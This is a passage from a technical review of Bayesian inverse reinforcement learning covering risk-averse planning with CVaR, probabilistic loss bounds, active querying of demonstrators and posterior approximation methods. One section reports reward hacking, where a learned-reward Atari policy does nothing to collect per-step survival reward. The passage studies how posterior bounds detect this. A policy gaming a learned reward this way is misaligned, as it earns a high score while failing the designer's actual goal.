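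The next step is to write CVaR without first sorting the returns, because the order depends on the policy. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that, with q as a fraction and pᵢ as the probability of sample i,

CVaR = maximum over σ of σ − (1/q) Σ pᵢ max(0, σ − xᵢ)

For route D at the worst 40%, σ = 7 gives 7 − 2.5 × 0.2 × 11 = 1.5, which is the correct value, the equally weighted average of −4 and 7. Setting σ = 8 gives only 1.25. Raising σ by one unit adds 1 to the first term and increases the subtracted term by the probability of returns below σ, divided by q. The expression therefore rises until a share q of the probability lies below σ, so the best σ is the VaR.

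The maximum with zero is the only part that isn't linear. Brown and colleagues replace it with a variable zᵢ, the shortfall of sample i below σ. The complete program chooses u, σ and all the zᵢ to maximise

λ Σ pᵢ xᵢ + (1 − λ) (σ − (1/q) Σ pᵢ zᵢ)

subject to the occupancy equations and

zᵢ ≥ σ − xᵢ, zᵢ ≥ 0, u(s, a) ≥ 0

Shortfalls lower the score, so maximizing it makes each one as small as the constraints allow, which is max(0, σ − xᵢ). The main text of the BROIL paper correctly has a minus sign before the shortfall term, but the appendix has a plus sign. The appendix version has no maximum, because larger shortfalls would raise the score without limit.

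Every expression is now linear, and standard software solves linear programs quickly. Once the posterior samples were available, a laptop solved a grid with 3,600 states in about two minutes. The formulation relies on known transition probabilities. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that in its setting, where other parameters of the process are also uncertain, the number of possible policies makes even maximising expected return NP-hard.

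BROIL's second version addresses the reference-point problem by replacing xᵢ with the policy's return minus the demonstrator's return under the same reward. Brown and colleagues call this difference baseline regret, although it compares the policy with the demonstrator instead of the best policy. They estimate the demonstrator's return from the average feature totals of the demonstrations. Adding a constant to a sampled reward now has no effect, and neither does potential shaping if the robot and the demonstrator start from the same states. If the robot and the demonstrator visit a feature equally often, uncertainty about its weight also cancels, so risk comes only from departures from the demonstrator's behaviour.

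### What BROIL did in two small problems

The first test used only a prior, with no demonstrations. A factory machine passes through four states as it ages, and in each state the owner can replace parts or do nothing. The cost of replacement follows a normal distribution. The cost of doing nothing follows a gamma distribution with a low mean but a tail that grows longer with age. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards from this prior. They set the discount factor to 0.95 and applied the risk criterion to the worst 1%.

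The program never replaced parts with λ = 1, but with λ = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest state and chose at random whether to replace them in the two middle states. Randomizing can help because, as with routes C and D under minimax regret, mixing two actions that are bad under different rewards can make the worst outcome milder. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved CVaR while lowering expected return only a little.

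In the second test, a robot saw one demonstration on a grid of white and red cells with unknown costs. The demonstrator left the grid through white cells only, and the demonstration didn't cover the top right corner, where a shortcut led through red cells. Brown and colleagues took 2,000 posterior samples with beta at 10 and weight vectors of length 1, and defined the tail as the worst 5%.

The optimal policy for the mean reward took the short cut. With λ = 0, the baseline-regret version avoided red completely, but the return version still crossed one red cell. To see why, suppose the detour has six white cells and the short cut has two white cells and one red. One possible reward gives −0.6 for white and −0.8 for red, and another gives 0 for white and −1 for red. The returns under the two rewards are −3.6 and 0 for the detour, and −2 and −1 for the short cut. The return version takes the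 short cut because its worst return is −2, compared with −3.6 for the detour. If the demonstrator crossed six white cells, subtracting the demonstrator's return gives 0 and 0 for the detour, and 1.6 and −1 for the short cut. The baseline-regret version therefore takes the detour, whose worst score is 0 rather than −1.

Neither answer is wrong. The return version protects the user against a low total return, even one that the demonstrator also accepted, while the baseline-regret version protects the user against doing worse than the demonstrator.

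BROIL had a higher expected return and better returns in the tail than maximum entropy IRL and a linear-programming relative of MWAL. The comparison used the same posterior that BROIL had optimised its policies for, so this result was almost certain in advance. It confirms that the program works, but testing whether caution helps requires a true reward that the robot doesn't know.

### Larger problems and a known true reward

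A linear program needs a list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, remove both requirements by adjusting the parameters of a policy, such as a neural network, in small steps. At each step their program runs the current policy, scores the same trajectories under every sampled reward, and finds the σ that maximises the CVaR formula. It then follows a weighted sum of the gradients of the returns, in which sample i has the weight

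pᵢ × (λ + (1 − λ)/q if xᵢ ≤ σ, or λ if xᵢ > σ)

With λ = 0.8 and the worst 5%, a reward in the tail gets a factor of 4.8 and any other reward gets 0.8, so the tail rewards count six times as much. Scoring more rewards takes more computation but no extra experience in the environment.

In one test, a simulated robot could cross a grey area to reach its goal faster. Being in the area was worth −500 or −40 with probability 0.05 each, and 0, 40 or 50 otherwise. Its average value was 5, but the average over the worst 10% was −270. Robots trained with a high λ drove straight through the area, and those with a low λ went almost completely around it. Training became unstable near λ = 0. The policy for λ = 0 had both a lower expected return and a worse CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.2, which couldn't happen if both policies were optimal.

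Javed and colleagues also used a true reward to compare their method with posterior mean planning. They inferred the posterior from a few human judgements about which of two demonstrations was better.

| Task | Measure | Mean reward | Policy-gradient BROIL | Tail | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting trash | Pieces collected | 1.6 | 8.4 | Worst 5% | 0.8 |
| Collecting trash | Steps in forbidden area | 1.2 | 0.1 | Worst 5% | 0.8 |
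| Robot arm | Steps at target | 94.5 | 102.0 | Worst 10% | 0.15 |
| Robot arm | Steps in uncertain area | 13.5 | 1.7 | Worst 10% | 0.15 |
| Boxing game | Hits scored minus hits taken | 1.6 | 23.9 | Worst 10% | 0.3 |

The cautious robot collected more trash. The judgements left it unclear whether the demonstrators liked trash collection or just being in the white area where the trash lay. The mean reward gave both about the same weight, so a robot could score well by staying in the white area. Some of the sampled rewards penalized being there, so a robot that also had to do well under those rewards had to collect trash.

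The results are encouraging, but each task had only one true reward, as in Choi and Kim's car race, so they don't contradict the theorem about the mean. For the trash and boxing tasks, the table also reports results for the best of several values of λ, chosen by true performance. Since λ = 1 is posterior mean planning, choosing the best λ afterwards can only favour BROIL. A user who could measure true performance wouldn't need to be cautious about the reward. The arm and boxing tests used only three training runs each.

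Javed and colleagues tried a smooth alternative to CVaR, the entropic risk measure, −(1/a) log E[exp(−aJ)], where J is the return and a sets the degree of caution. It ranks policies in the same order as the average of the curved function 1 − exp(−aJ), so it also requires a common zero point. Its results were similar to CVaR's.

### How much caution, and about what

Caution can keep a robot away from good things as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Brown and colleagues mention self-driving cars that won't merge onto a busy road. CVaR is less extreme than maxmin because it gives little weight to a very improbable reward, and λ reduces the caution further. More evidence also helps, since *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proves that its feasible set can only shrink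 with more demonstrators, even imperfect ones, and the worst case over a smaller set can't be worse. But evidence about grass and dirt never shrinks the range of possible rewards for lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will have to ask.

Choosing the level of risk is another problem, because the demonstrations don't determine q or λ. A robot that maximises CVaR takes route C at the worst 40% and route D at the worst 50%, and a customer is unlikely to have a firm opinion about which percentage is right. Brown and colleagues reply that BROIL can compute policies for many values of λ and show how much each lowers the average return. A customer can probably say whether a guaranteed 2 is better than a 20% risk of −4 with 7 or 8 otherwise. This works for a few routes, but with hundreds of uncertain features it is much harder to explain what the worst 5% contains.

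The prior also has more influence on a tail than on a mean. Suppose the demonstrations give no information about lava, and its reward has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average reward over the worst 5% of this distribution is −2.06. Doubling the standard deviation makes it −4.13, although the mean is still 0. The prior's shape matters too, especially far out in the tail. The average over the worst 1% is −2.67 for the Gaussian and −3.47 for a Laplace prior with the same standard deviation. A designer who asks for more caution about unfamiliar things therefore relies more on numbers that nobody has checked against evidence. Maxmin has a similar problem because it needs a bound on the rewards, and Lazzati and Metelli note that it isn't clear what bias a given bound introduces.

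Even with a good prior, estimates of the tail depend on few samples. The worst 1% of BROIL's 2,000 samples for the machine was 20 rewards. A catastrophic reward with a probability of 0.1% would be missing from 2,000 independent samples about 14% of the time, and successive samples from a Markov chain are not independent. Optimising makes this worse because it favours a policy that does well on the particular bad rewards sampled, so the policy's performance in the tail is overestimated. Testing the policy on fresh samples from the posterior would reveal the overestimate, but not an error in the posterior itself.

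One response is to be cautious about the probabilities as well. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) replaces a single probability distribution with a credal set, a set of distributions that the data allow. Its experiment involves crashes rather than unknown preferences. Each planner had seen most cells of a grid many times but a hazardous one only k times. The planner that maximised expected reward under the best estimate always entered the hazard. The one that maximised CVaR under the same estimate also entered it when k was small, because the hazard did not appear in the estimate. Only the planner that used the credal set was safe throughout. A risk measure therefore does not protect against a risk that the distribution leaves out, and the same would hold for a posterior over rewards that is too narrow. But a wider set also produces more caution, which makes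 the pot-of-gold problem worse.

Finally, caution reduces average return. Taking route C instead of D lowers it by 3.3 per delivery. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which infers a reward from several that a designer wrote for different environments, uses the posterior mean and leaves risk-averse planning as an option. Using the mean is probably right for the company with 1,000 customers, unless the fifth of them who would get −4 each time have a claim to better treatment. A single customer, for whom the same mistake would affect every delivery, might reasonably accept the lower average, but only if they can't tell the robot which reward is theirs.

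## Bounding the loss of a policy and asking for more demonstrations

A robot that keeps the whole posterior can estimate how bad its policy might be. If it kept only one reward, it would choose the policy that is optimal for that reward and calculate a loss of zero. Route D loses 2 under both R1 and R2, and 6 under R3, so its loss is at most 2 with probability 0.8. Route A's loss is at most 7 with the same probability.

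*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) extends this calculation to problems with infinitely many possible rewards. It is meant for cases like a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed, where the staff want a bound on the policy loss before using it on patients. The bound works for any policy, including one written by hand.

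### From sampled rewards to a bound

The method has five steps:

1. Fix the scale of the reward by requiring the absolute values of the feature weights to sum to one. Otherwise, doubling the reward would double the loss.
2. Draw N rewards from the posterior, using a version of PolicyWalk that keeps to this scale.
3. Under each sampled reward, subtract the policy's return from the best possible return.
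4. Sort the N losses from smallest to largest.
5. Report the loss at a rank high enough that it probably isn't below the chosen quantile of the posterior.

Suppose a designer wants to bound the 95% quantile of the loss, which is its VaR at the worst 5%, and draws 1,000 independent rewards. Each sampled loss has a 95% chance of falling below the true quantile. The number that do so has a binomial distribution with mean 950 and standard deviation √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 6.9. The 950th loss is a reasonable estimate, but it is too low about half the time. For 95% confidence, Brown and Niekum go up by 1.645 standard deviations:

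k = Nα + 1.645 √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up

Here α is the quantile, 0.95. The formula gives 950 + 11.3 − 0.5 = 960.8, so they would report the 961st loss. Strict counting gives the 962nd, because the kth loss reaches the quantile only if at most k − 1 losses fall below it. The difference is small because the 961st loss gives 94% confidence.

If the 962nd loss is 0.34, then with 95% confidence, at least 95% of the posterior lies on rewards under which the robot's policy loses no more than 0.34. Fewer than 59 samples would not be enough for such a bound, because the chance that every sample falls below the 95th percentile of the loss would exceed 5%.

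### What each percentage covers

The 95% confidence covers only sampling error. With 100,000 independent samples, the robot would report the loss at rank 95,114, which is very close to the 95% point. Successive samples from a Markov chain are correlated, so Brown and Niekum keep only every 20th. The other 95% is a share of the posterior. Drawing more samples makes the estimate of the quantile more precise but doesn't change the posterior, which requires more evidence.

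Neither percentage guarantees anything about a particular demonstrator. If true rewards come from the prior and demonstrators follow the softmax model, the 95% quantile is at least as large as the true loss for at least 95% of demonstrators on average. A customer whose reward is R3 loses 6 on route D, even though the robot correctly assigned a probability of 0.8 to a loss of at most 2.

The bound also depends on beta. In one test, the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time. With beta at 50, the bound was often below the true loss, because the model treated mistakes as preferences. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds. Brown and Niekum also removed repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations. If a demonstrator chose well nine times in a state and badly once, the posterior used one choice of each kind. This discards the evidence that the bad choice was a rare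 mistake.

### Comparison with feature-count bounds

A simpler bound needs no posterior. If the demonstrator is optimal, the policy loss is w · (μ(demonstrator) − μ(π)). If the absolute values of the weights sum to one, the loss is at most the largest absolute difference in any one feature's total, which it reaches when all the weight is on that feature. But the reward that produces this worst case may be very improbable given the demonstrations.

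Brown and Niekum compared the two bounds on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight kinds of terrain. The feature-count bound never fell below the true loss. The posterior bounds rarely fell below it and were often four times tighter.

Brown and Niekum also applied their bound to policies from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, for which Syed and Schapire had proved a bound that holds with 95% probability whatever the true reward is. Brown and Niekum's bound at the worst 5% exceeded the true loss by an average of 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and it was valid in 98% of the grids. Syed and Schapire's bound was about 143 after one demonstration and 48 after nine. Both values are useless here because no policy could lose more than 10, given that the rewards of two cells can differ by at most 1 and the discount factor was 0.9. Syed and Schapire's bound would need about 200 demonstrations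 to fall below 10, and 23,146 to reach 0.94.

In a driving simulation, the robot saw one demonstration of 100 steps. The demonstrator changed lanes at random but never hit a car or left the road. Brown and Niekum then bounded the loss of three policies:

| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | Posterior bound, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
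| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranks the safe driver last because that driver uses the right lane much more than the demonstrator did. A reward that depended strongly on the lane would make the demonstrator's random lane changes improbable, so such a reward has little weight in the posterior.

### Sampling rewards from rankings

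Every posterior sample in these tests required planning for a new reward. That is practical on a small grid but not in a video game, where planning for a single reward can take hours. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid planning by using a different kind of evidence. In their method, Bayesian REX, someone ranks the demonstrations, and the likelihood of preferring trajectory j to trajectory i is

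P(j preferred to i) = exp(β R(j)) / [exp(β R(i)) + exp(β R(j))]

where R(j) is the total reward along trajectory j. This is the softmax formula applied to two trajectories instead of a set of actions. It compares trajectories that are already on record, so it needs no Q-values.

A second shortcut reduces the computation needed for each sample. Before sampling, a neural network learns to summarise the game screen in 64 features. Its training tasks include predicting the next state, the action taken between two screens, and the rankings. The program then freezes the network and treats the reward as a weighted sum of the features. It adds up the features along each demonstration once, so testing a new set of weights takes only a few multiplications.

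Twelve demonstrations gave 66 ranked pairs, and a laptop drew 100,000 samples from the posterior in about five minutes. Brown and colleagues estimate that the usual method would need more than 10 hours on a graphics processor for one sample. But the faster method's posterior covers only the weights, so if the network doesn't represent something that matters to the demonstrator, every sampled reward omits it.

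On small grids, where both methods are practical, the better choice depended on the demonstrations. With two ranked random trajectories, Bayesian REX had an average policy loss of 1.78, compared with 0.04 for ordinary Bayesian IRL with two optimal demonstrations. With 20 of each, the loss was 0.006 for Bayesian REX and 0.009 for ordinary Bayesian IRL. When both methods received the random trajectories, ordinary Bayesian IRL had a loss of around 3 regardless of how many there were, because it assumed that they were nearly optimal.

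For five Atari games, Brown and colleagues trained one policy on the posterior mean reward and another on the MAP reward, without giving either policy the game's score. T-REX, an earlier method, finds a maximum-likelihood reward from the same rankings. The table gives average scores over 30 games.

| Game | Best demonstration | Mean reward | MAP reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 | 3,335.7 |
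| Breakout | 32 | 390.7 | 393.1 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 487.7 | 135.0 | 586.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 734.7 | 606.0 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,118.8 | 961.3 | 1,032.5 |

Every policy beat the best demonstration, which is possible because a ranking indicates the direction of improvement. Policies trained on the mean reward scored clearly higher than those trained on the MAP reward in Enduro and Seaquest, while the differences in the other three games were small compared with the variation between episodes. (Two tables in the paper's appendix swap the mean and MAP columns, but its separate evaluations of the policies agree with the scores above.) The results weakly favour the mean. Averaging over 30 episodes reduces the effect of chance in play but not in training, so a second training run might have given different scores.

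### A policy that does nothing

Brown and colleagues then used the posterior to evaluate policies without the game's score. They bounded each policy's return instead of its loss, because bounding the loss would have required the best return under every sampled reward. One policy, D, was a player partly trained on the true score. Another did nothing and scored 0 in every game.

| Game | D: mean return | D: return at worst 5% | Nothing: mean return | Nothing: return at worst 5% |
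|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 57.6 | 31.5 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Enduro | 526.2 | 192.9 | 245.9 | −31.7 |
| Seaquest | 55.8 | 25.3 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |
| Space Invaders | 150.5 | 63.8 | 18.8 | 3.8 |

In Beam Rider, a player who does nothing survives for 99,994 steps, until the emulator times out, while D lasts about 3,000. Better demonstrations tend to last longer, so a learned reward may include a little for every step survived, which a player can exploit by doing nothing. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted.

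The mean return favours doing nothing in Beam Rider, but at least 5% of the sampled rewards give doing nothing a return of −1,557.1 or less. Small differences between sampled rewards add up over a long game, so a difference of 0.01 per step becomes about 1,000 over 99,994 steps.

The same test fails in Seaquest, where doing nothing has a high return even at the worst 5%, because nearly all the sampled rewards share the same mistake. Adding one ranked demonstration of doing nothing lowered that return to −578.2.

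A good policy can also have a low return in the tail of the posterior, so a low tail return is a reason to ask for more evidence. In Breakout, the policy trained on the MAP reward scored 401, but the 5th percentile of its return under the posterior was −370.2, compared with 1.0 for doing nothing. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the rankings did not show whether hitting the higher bricks was good. After Brown and colleagues added one trajectory from each policy to the rankings, the 5th percentile rose to 289.1 for the MAP policy and fell to −13.5 for doing nothing.

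### Asking where the loss could be large

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses the loss bound to choose which states to ask the demonstrator about. Its method, ActiveVaR, plans for the MAP reward and computes a high quantile of the resulting policy's loss from each starting state. It asks the demonstrator what to do in the state where this quantile is highest, updates the posterior, and repeats until the highest value falls below a threshold.

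An older method by Manuel Lopes and colleagues queries states where the demonstrator's action probabilities are most uncertain, which can waste queries. In one grid, every path from the right-hand side crosses a blue cell with an unknown penalty, so the penalty can't affect the choice of path from there. ActiveVaR therefore queries a yellow cell, while the older method queries a cell beside another blue cell.

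On a grid with few informative states, random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the largest policy loss below 0.01. ActiveVaR also helped a robot learn where to put a vase on a cluttered table. It chose the layouts in which the robot's placement might be furthest from the one the demonstrator wanted, and the robot made smaller errors than it did with random layouts.

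The robot can also show the person a path and ask which parts are good or bad. A rival method, which chooses the path expected to be most informative about the reward, learned more per question than ActiveVaR. But it took 866 seconds to choose each path, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds.

Bajgar and colleagues' work on PAC apprenticeship learning points out a weakness of ActiveVaR, which is that the state with the largest possible loss may not be where the most harmful mistake happens. Suppose a robot chooses between two doors, with rewards of 2 and −2, and both lead to a room with two levers, with rewards of 10 and −10. The robot has no information about which door or lever is better. With a discount factor of 0.9, the largest possible loss is 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 starting from the doors and 20 starting from the room, so ActiveVaR requests a demonstration at the doors.

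If the robot is equally likely to start in either place, its expected loss is 10.5. A correct answer about the doors reduces this to 9.5, while a correct answer about the levers reduces it to 1. Bajgar and colleagues suggest looking instead at the immediate loss, which is the value the robot loses by taking one action and then acting optimally. This loss is 4 at the doors and 20 at the levers.

### When to stop

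A threshold for the loss needs a meaningful unit. Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the loss by the best return, so that a 5% loss means the policy earns 95% of the best return. But the zero point of returns is arbitrary. If the best policy returns 10 and the robot's policy returns 9, adding 90 to both reduces the loss from 10% to 1%. The formula also gives a negative percentage if the best return is negative.

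Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a random policy as the reference:

normalised loss = (best return − robot's return) / (best return − random policy's return)

If the random policy returns 0 in the example, the normalised loss is 10% both before and after adding 90 to every return. Multiplying all the returns by a positive number doesn't change it either. However, the normalised loss depends on how badly the random policy performs. If random actions would often send the robot off a cliff, even a poor policy may have a normalised loss of only 1%.

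The robot stops asking for demonstrations when a high quantile of this loss falls below the user's threshold. On 5 × 5 grids with four features, the bounds were high after one or two demonstrations and close to zero after five or six. They covered the true loss in almost every grid. In a user study, robots using this approach reached the performance users wanted without needing too many demonstrations or perfectly optimal ones.

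Simpler stopping rules end the demonstrations once the policy stops changing or correctly predicts a few held-out demonstrations. Both can stop too early if the demonstrations are redundant. If someone shows a robot the same walk across dry grass five times, the robot has no reason to change its policy, even though it has learned nothing about mud. The posterior over the value of mud can remain wide, so the loss bound stays high if the robot might have to cross mud.

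A robot that checks the bound after every demonstration is more likely to stop too early, because any of the checks may use samples that happen to make the bound too low. Drawing more samples reduces this risk. Checking repeatedly doesn't otherwise bias the posterior if the prior and likelihood are right.

### A guarantee that the questions will end

Bajgar and colleagues want a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning its loss is less than ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. Their method, PAC-EIG, is to request the demonstration expected to give the most information about the robot's mistakes.

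For each alternative action separately, PAC-EIG measures information about whether it is no better than the robot's choice, better by less than (1 − γ)ε, or better by at least that much. Measuring information about the total loss instead could miss useful demonstrations. Suppose one action is worth 0 and two others are worth 50 and −100, but the robot doesn't know which of those two is which. It takes the safe 0 and knows that it is losing exactly 50. The robot has nothing more to learn about the size of the loss, although a correct answer from the demonstrator would eliminate it.

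The proof that the questions end has four steps:

1. If a policy's total loss is at least ε, its immediate loss must be at least (1 − γ)ε in some state, because smaller losses at every step would add up to less than ε.
2. If no policy meets the PAC condition, the robot's policy has a loss of at least ε with probability greater than δ. With S states, at least one state must then have a probability of δ/S or more of such an immediate loss.
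3. A softmax demonstrator would act differently in that state depending on whether the robot's action was right. Watching the demonstrator there therefore gives at least some minimum expected amount of information.
4. The robot's initial uncertainty about its mistakes is finite, so it can't keep gaining this minimum amount forever.

With A actions, the expected number of questions is at most

4 log(3) A³ (A − 1)⁴ S² / [δ (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²]

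For a 10 × 10 grid with five actions, beta at 4, a discount factor of 0.9, and ε and δ both at 0.1, the bound is about nine trillion. Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that it is tight. In their experiments on such grids, with only two possible starting cells, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the robot is expected to visit often met the PAC condition within 50 questions and reached zero true loss. Unweighted PAC-EIG, the only version the formal proof covers, performed about as well as ActiveVaR. On 8 × 8 grids where the robot could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched the new methods.

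A third environment contained a jail cell in which every action had the same effect. One earlier method requests demonstrations in the states where the demonstrator's actions are hardest to predict, so it kept selecting the jail and learned nothing. PAC-EIG led to an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 runs.

The guarantee assumes a finite number of states and actions, known transition probabilities, and a softmax demonstrator with known beta. Its probability is also calculated under the posterior, so a bad prior could lead the robot to stop asking for demonstrations while its policy was still poor.

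*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that doesn't use a prior. The learner chooses the environment in which the demonstrator acts, for example by changing the friction of an object. It keeps an estimate of the reward weights and a region around that estimate, instead of a posterior. Whatever the true weights are, this region contains the part of them that the available environments can reveal, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random demonstrations.

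The learner first tries every environment in turn, then chooses those that reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain. After n rounds, its largest policy loss across the available environments is roughly proportional to 1/n. In experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

This guarantee applies only after a number of initial rounds that depends on the unknown reward. The theory also assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus of known strength for unpredictability. Villin and colleagues show that if the assumed strength is wrong, the guarantee still holds with an extra error proportional to how far the demonstrator is from optimal under the assumed model.

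## When the posterior itself is wrong

A posterior mean, a CVaR policy and a loss bound are only as good as the posterior they come from. A program may compute the posterior badly, which more computing time or a better algorithm can fix. The model of the demonstrator may also be wrong, and then a better algorithm only approximates the wrong posterior more accurately.

### Fitting a distribution instead of sampling

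PolicyWalk has to find the optimal Q-values for every reward it proposes. In problems that need neural networks, this can take hours of training for each of thousands of rewards. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) avoids this with variational inference, which searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior.

Their method, AVRIL, trains two neural networks together. One outputs a mean and a variance for each reward, which define a Gaussian distribution q. The other outputs a single Q-value for each action. For every recorded step, training tries to increase

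log P(a | s) − KL(q, prior) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))

The first term is high when the Q-values predict the demonstrator's action. The second keeps q close to the prior. The third is high when q gives high probability to the reward that the Q-values imply, which is Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) by the Bellman equation. The program never solves a planning problem and needs no simulator.

Chan and van der Schaar applied AVRIL to records of intensive-care patients. It predicted the doctors' choice of ventilation and antibiotics correctly 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.0% for a network trained to copy the actions directly. The learned reward for ventilating a patient rose as blood oxygen fell, which makes medical sense. Neither result tests whether q is as wide as it should be.

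There is reason to doubt that the width of AVRIL's posterior reflects the evidence. Many Q-functions usually fit the demonstrations, but AVRIL keeps only one and ties the rewards to it. Suppose the prior for a reward has mean 0 and variance 1, and the Q-values always imply a reward of 0. The variance that maximises the last two terms of AVRIL's objective is then 1 − λ. The number of visits to the state cancels out, because each visit adds both terms again. The standard deviation is 0.95 when λ is 0.1, 0.32 when λ is 0.9, and zero when λ is 1. In this simple case, the designer's choice of λ sets the width, and the amount of evidence has no effect.

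On a grid of nine cells, Bajgar and colleagues tested a version of AVRIL that is given the transition probabilities. With λ at 0.1, it essentially returned the prior. With λ at 0.5, the posterior standard deviation was below 0.001 in eight of the nine cells.

### Working backwards from Q-values

Going from a reward to its optimal Q-values requires planning, but going the other way takes one line of arithmetic:

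R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, b)], taking the maximum over actions b

ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, proposes Q-values and calculates the reward from them. It computes the likelihood from the Q-values and the prior density from the reward. To convert that prior density into a density over Q-values, it multiplies by det(I − γP), where P contains the transition probabilities under the best actions. The determinant corrects for how the change of variables stretches volume. Lazzati and Metelli had to make the same kind of correction in their priors.

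These calculations take little enough compute to differentiate that ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that uses the slope of the density to make long moves that it is still likely to accept. On a 12 × 12 grid, PolicyWalk took 246 seconds to produce the equivalent of one independent sample, and ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds. On a 3 × 3 grid, the two methods' samples did not differ significantly in statistical tests.

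The posterior samples on the small grid also included two explanations for why the demonstrator walked to the cell where the task ended. That cell might have had a positive reward, or the demonstrator might have been escaping negative rewards elsewhere. A single reward estimate would hide this ambiguity. The posterior allowed a negative reward for the final cell only when other cells had negative rewards too. AVRIL's posterior, by contrast, was so narrow that the true rewards of both the goal and a hazard were extremely improbable under it.

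ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems. On three standard control tasks, it took 2 to 19 hours, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

Bajgar and colleagues' 2026 method, Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL), combines the two approaches. Like AVRIL, it fits a distribution instead of sampling, but it fits a distribution over Q-values that includes the correlations between them. The correlations matter because behaviour reveals the differences between Q-values but not their level. If two Q-values each have a standard deviation of 10 and their correlation is 0.995, their difference has a standard deviation of only 1.

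QVIRL needs the distribution of the best Q-value in the next state to get from Q-values to rewards. The maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, so the program adds one action at a time and replaces each intermediate maximum with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. It also averages the softmax over the uncertainty in the Q-values. With beta at 2, an action whose Q-value is exactly 1 higher than the alternative has a probability of 88%. If the difference has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, QVIRL's formula gives 79%.

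### How often the intervals contained the true reward

Bajgar and colleagues tested the methods on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each. The posterior's 90% credible interval contained a cell's true reward 88.8% of the time for ValueWalk, 90.1% for QVIRL and 52.1% for AVRIL. They had even given AVRIL an advantage by choosing the λ that brought it closest to ValueWalk on ten other grids.

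A method can have good coverage without having learned anything, because when true rewards are drawn from the prior, the prior's own 90% intervals contain them 90% of the time. Bajgar and colleagues therefore measured how far each method's probability would have to move to match ValueWalk's posterior. The average distance was 0.49 for QVIRL and 1.70 for AVRIL.

All three methods were given the true beta, and their prior was the distribution that had generated the rewards, so the test measures almost only errors of computation. The prior did leave out the fact that the cells with the highest rewards always ended the task, which may be why even ValueWalk fell slightly short of 90%.

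### What a bad approximation does to each criterion

Bajgar and colleagues then planned twice with each posterior, once to maximize expected return and once to maximize CVaR at the worst 10%. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy under the true reward and 100 is the best possible. The last two columns use ValueWalk's posterior to evaluate every policy, so their values can exceed 100.

| Policy | Return under true reward | Expected return | Average over worst 10% |
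|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

With ValueWalk's posterior, optimising CVaR instead of the mean raised the average over the worst 10% by only 2.2 and lowered the expected return by 4.4. The tail averages have standard errors of more than 2, and the returns under the true reward were practically the same. Optimising the mean with AVRIL's posterior instead of ValueWalk's lowered the expected return by 107 and produced a policy that did worse than acting at random.

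The choice of criterion mattered most when the posterior was bad. Optimising CVaR raised AVRIL's true return by 59, although it remained far below the other methods. Bajgar and colleagues write that optimising CVaR lowered the mean return for every method, but in their results it raised AVRIL's. For QVIRL, it lowered the expected return by 16.8 and improved the tail by only 0.7, probably because QVIRL's approximation is less accurate there.

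A Gaussian approximation can easily get the tail wrong. In the nine-cell example, many of the true posteriors had a longer tail towards negative rewards, which no Gaussian can reproduce. Suppose the penalty for entering a cell has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The average penalty over the worst 10% is 3.3, but a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation gives 2.8. The approximation leaves the mean unchanged, so it affects only the cautious planner.

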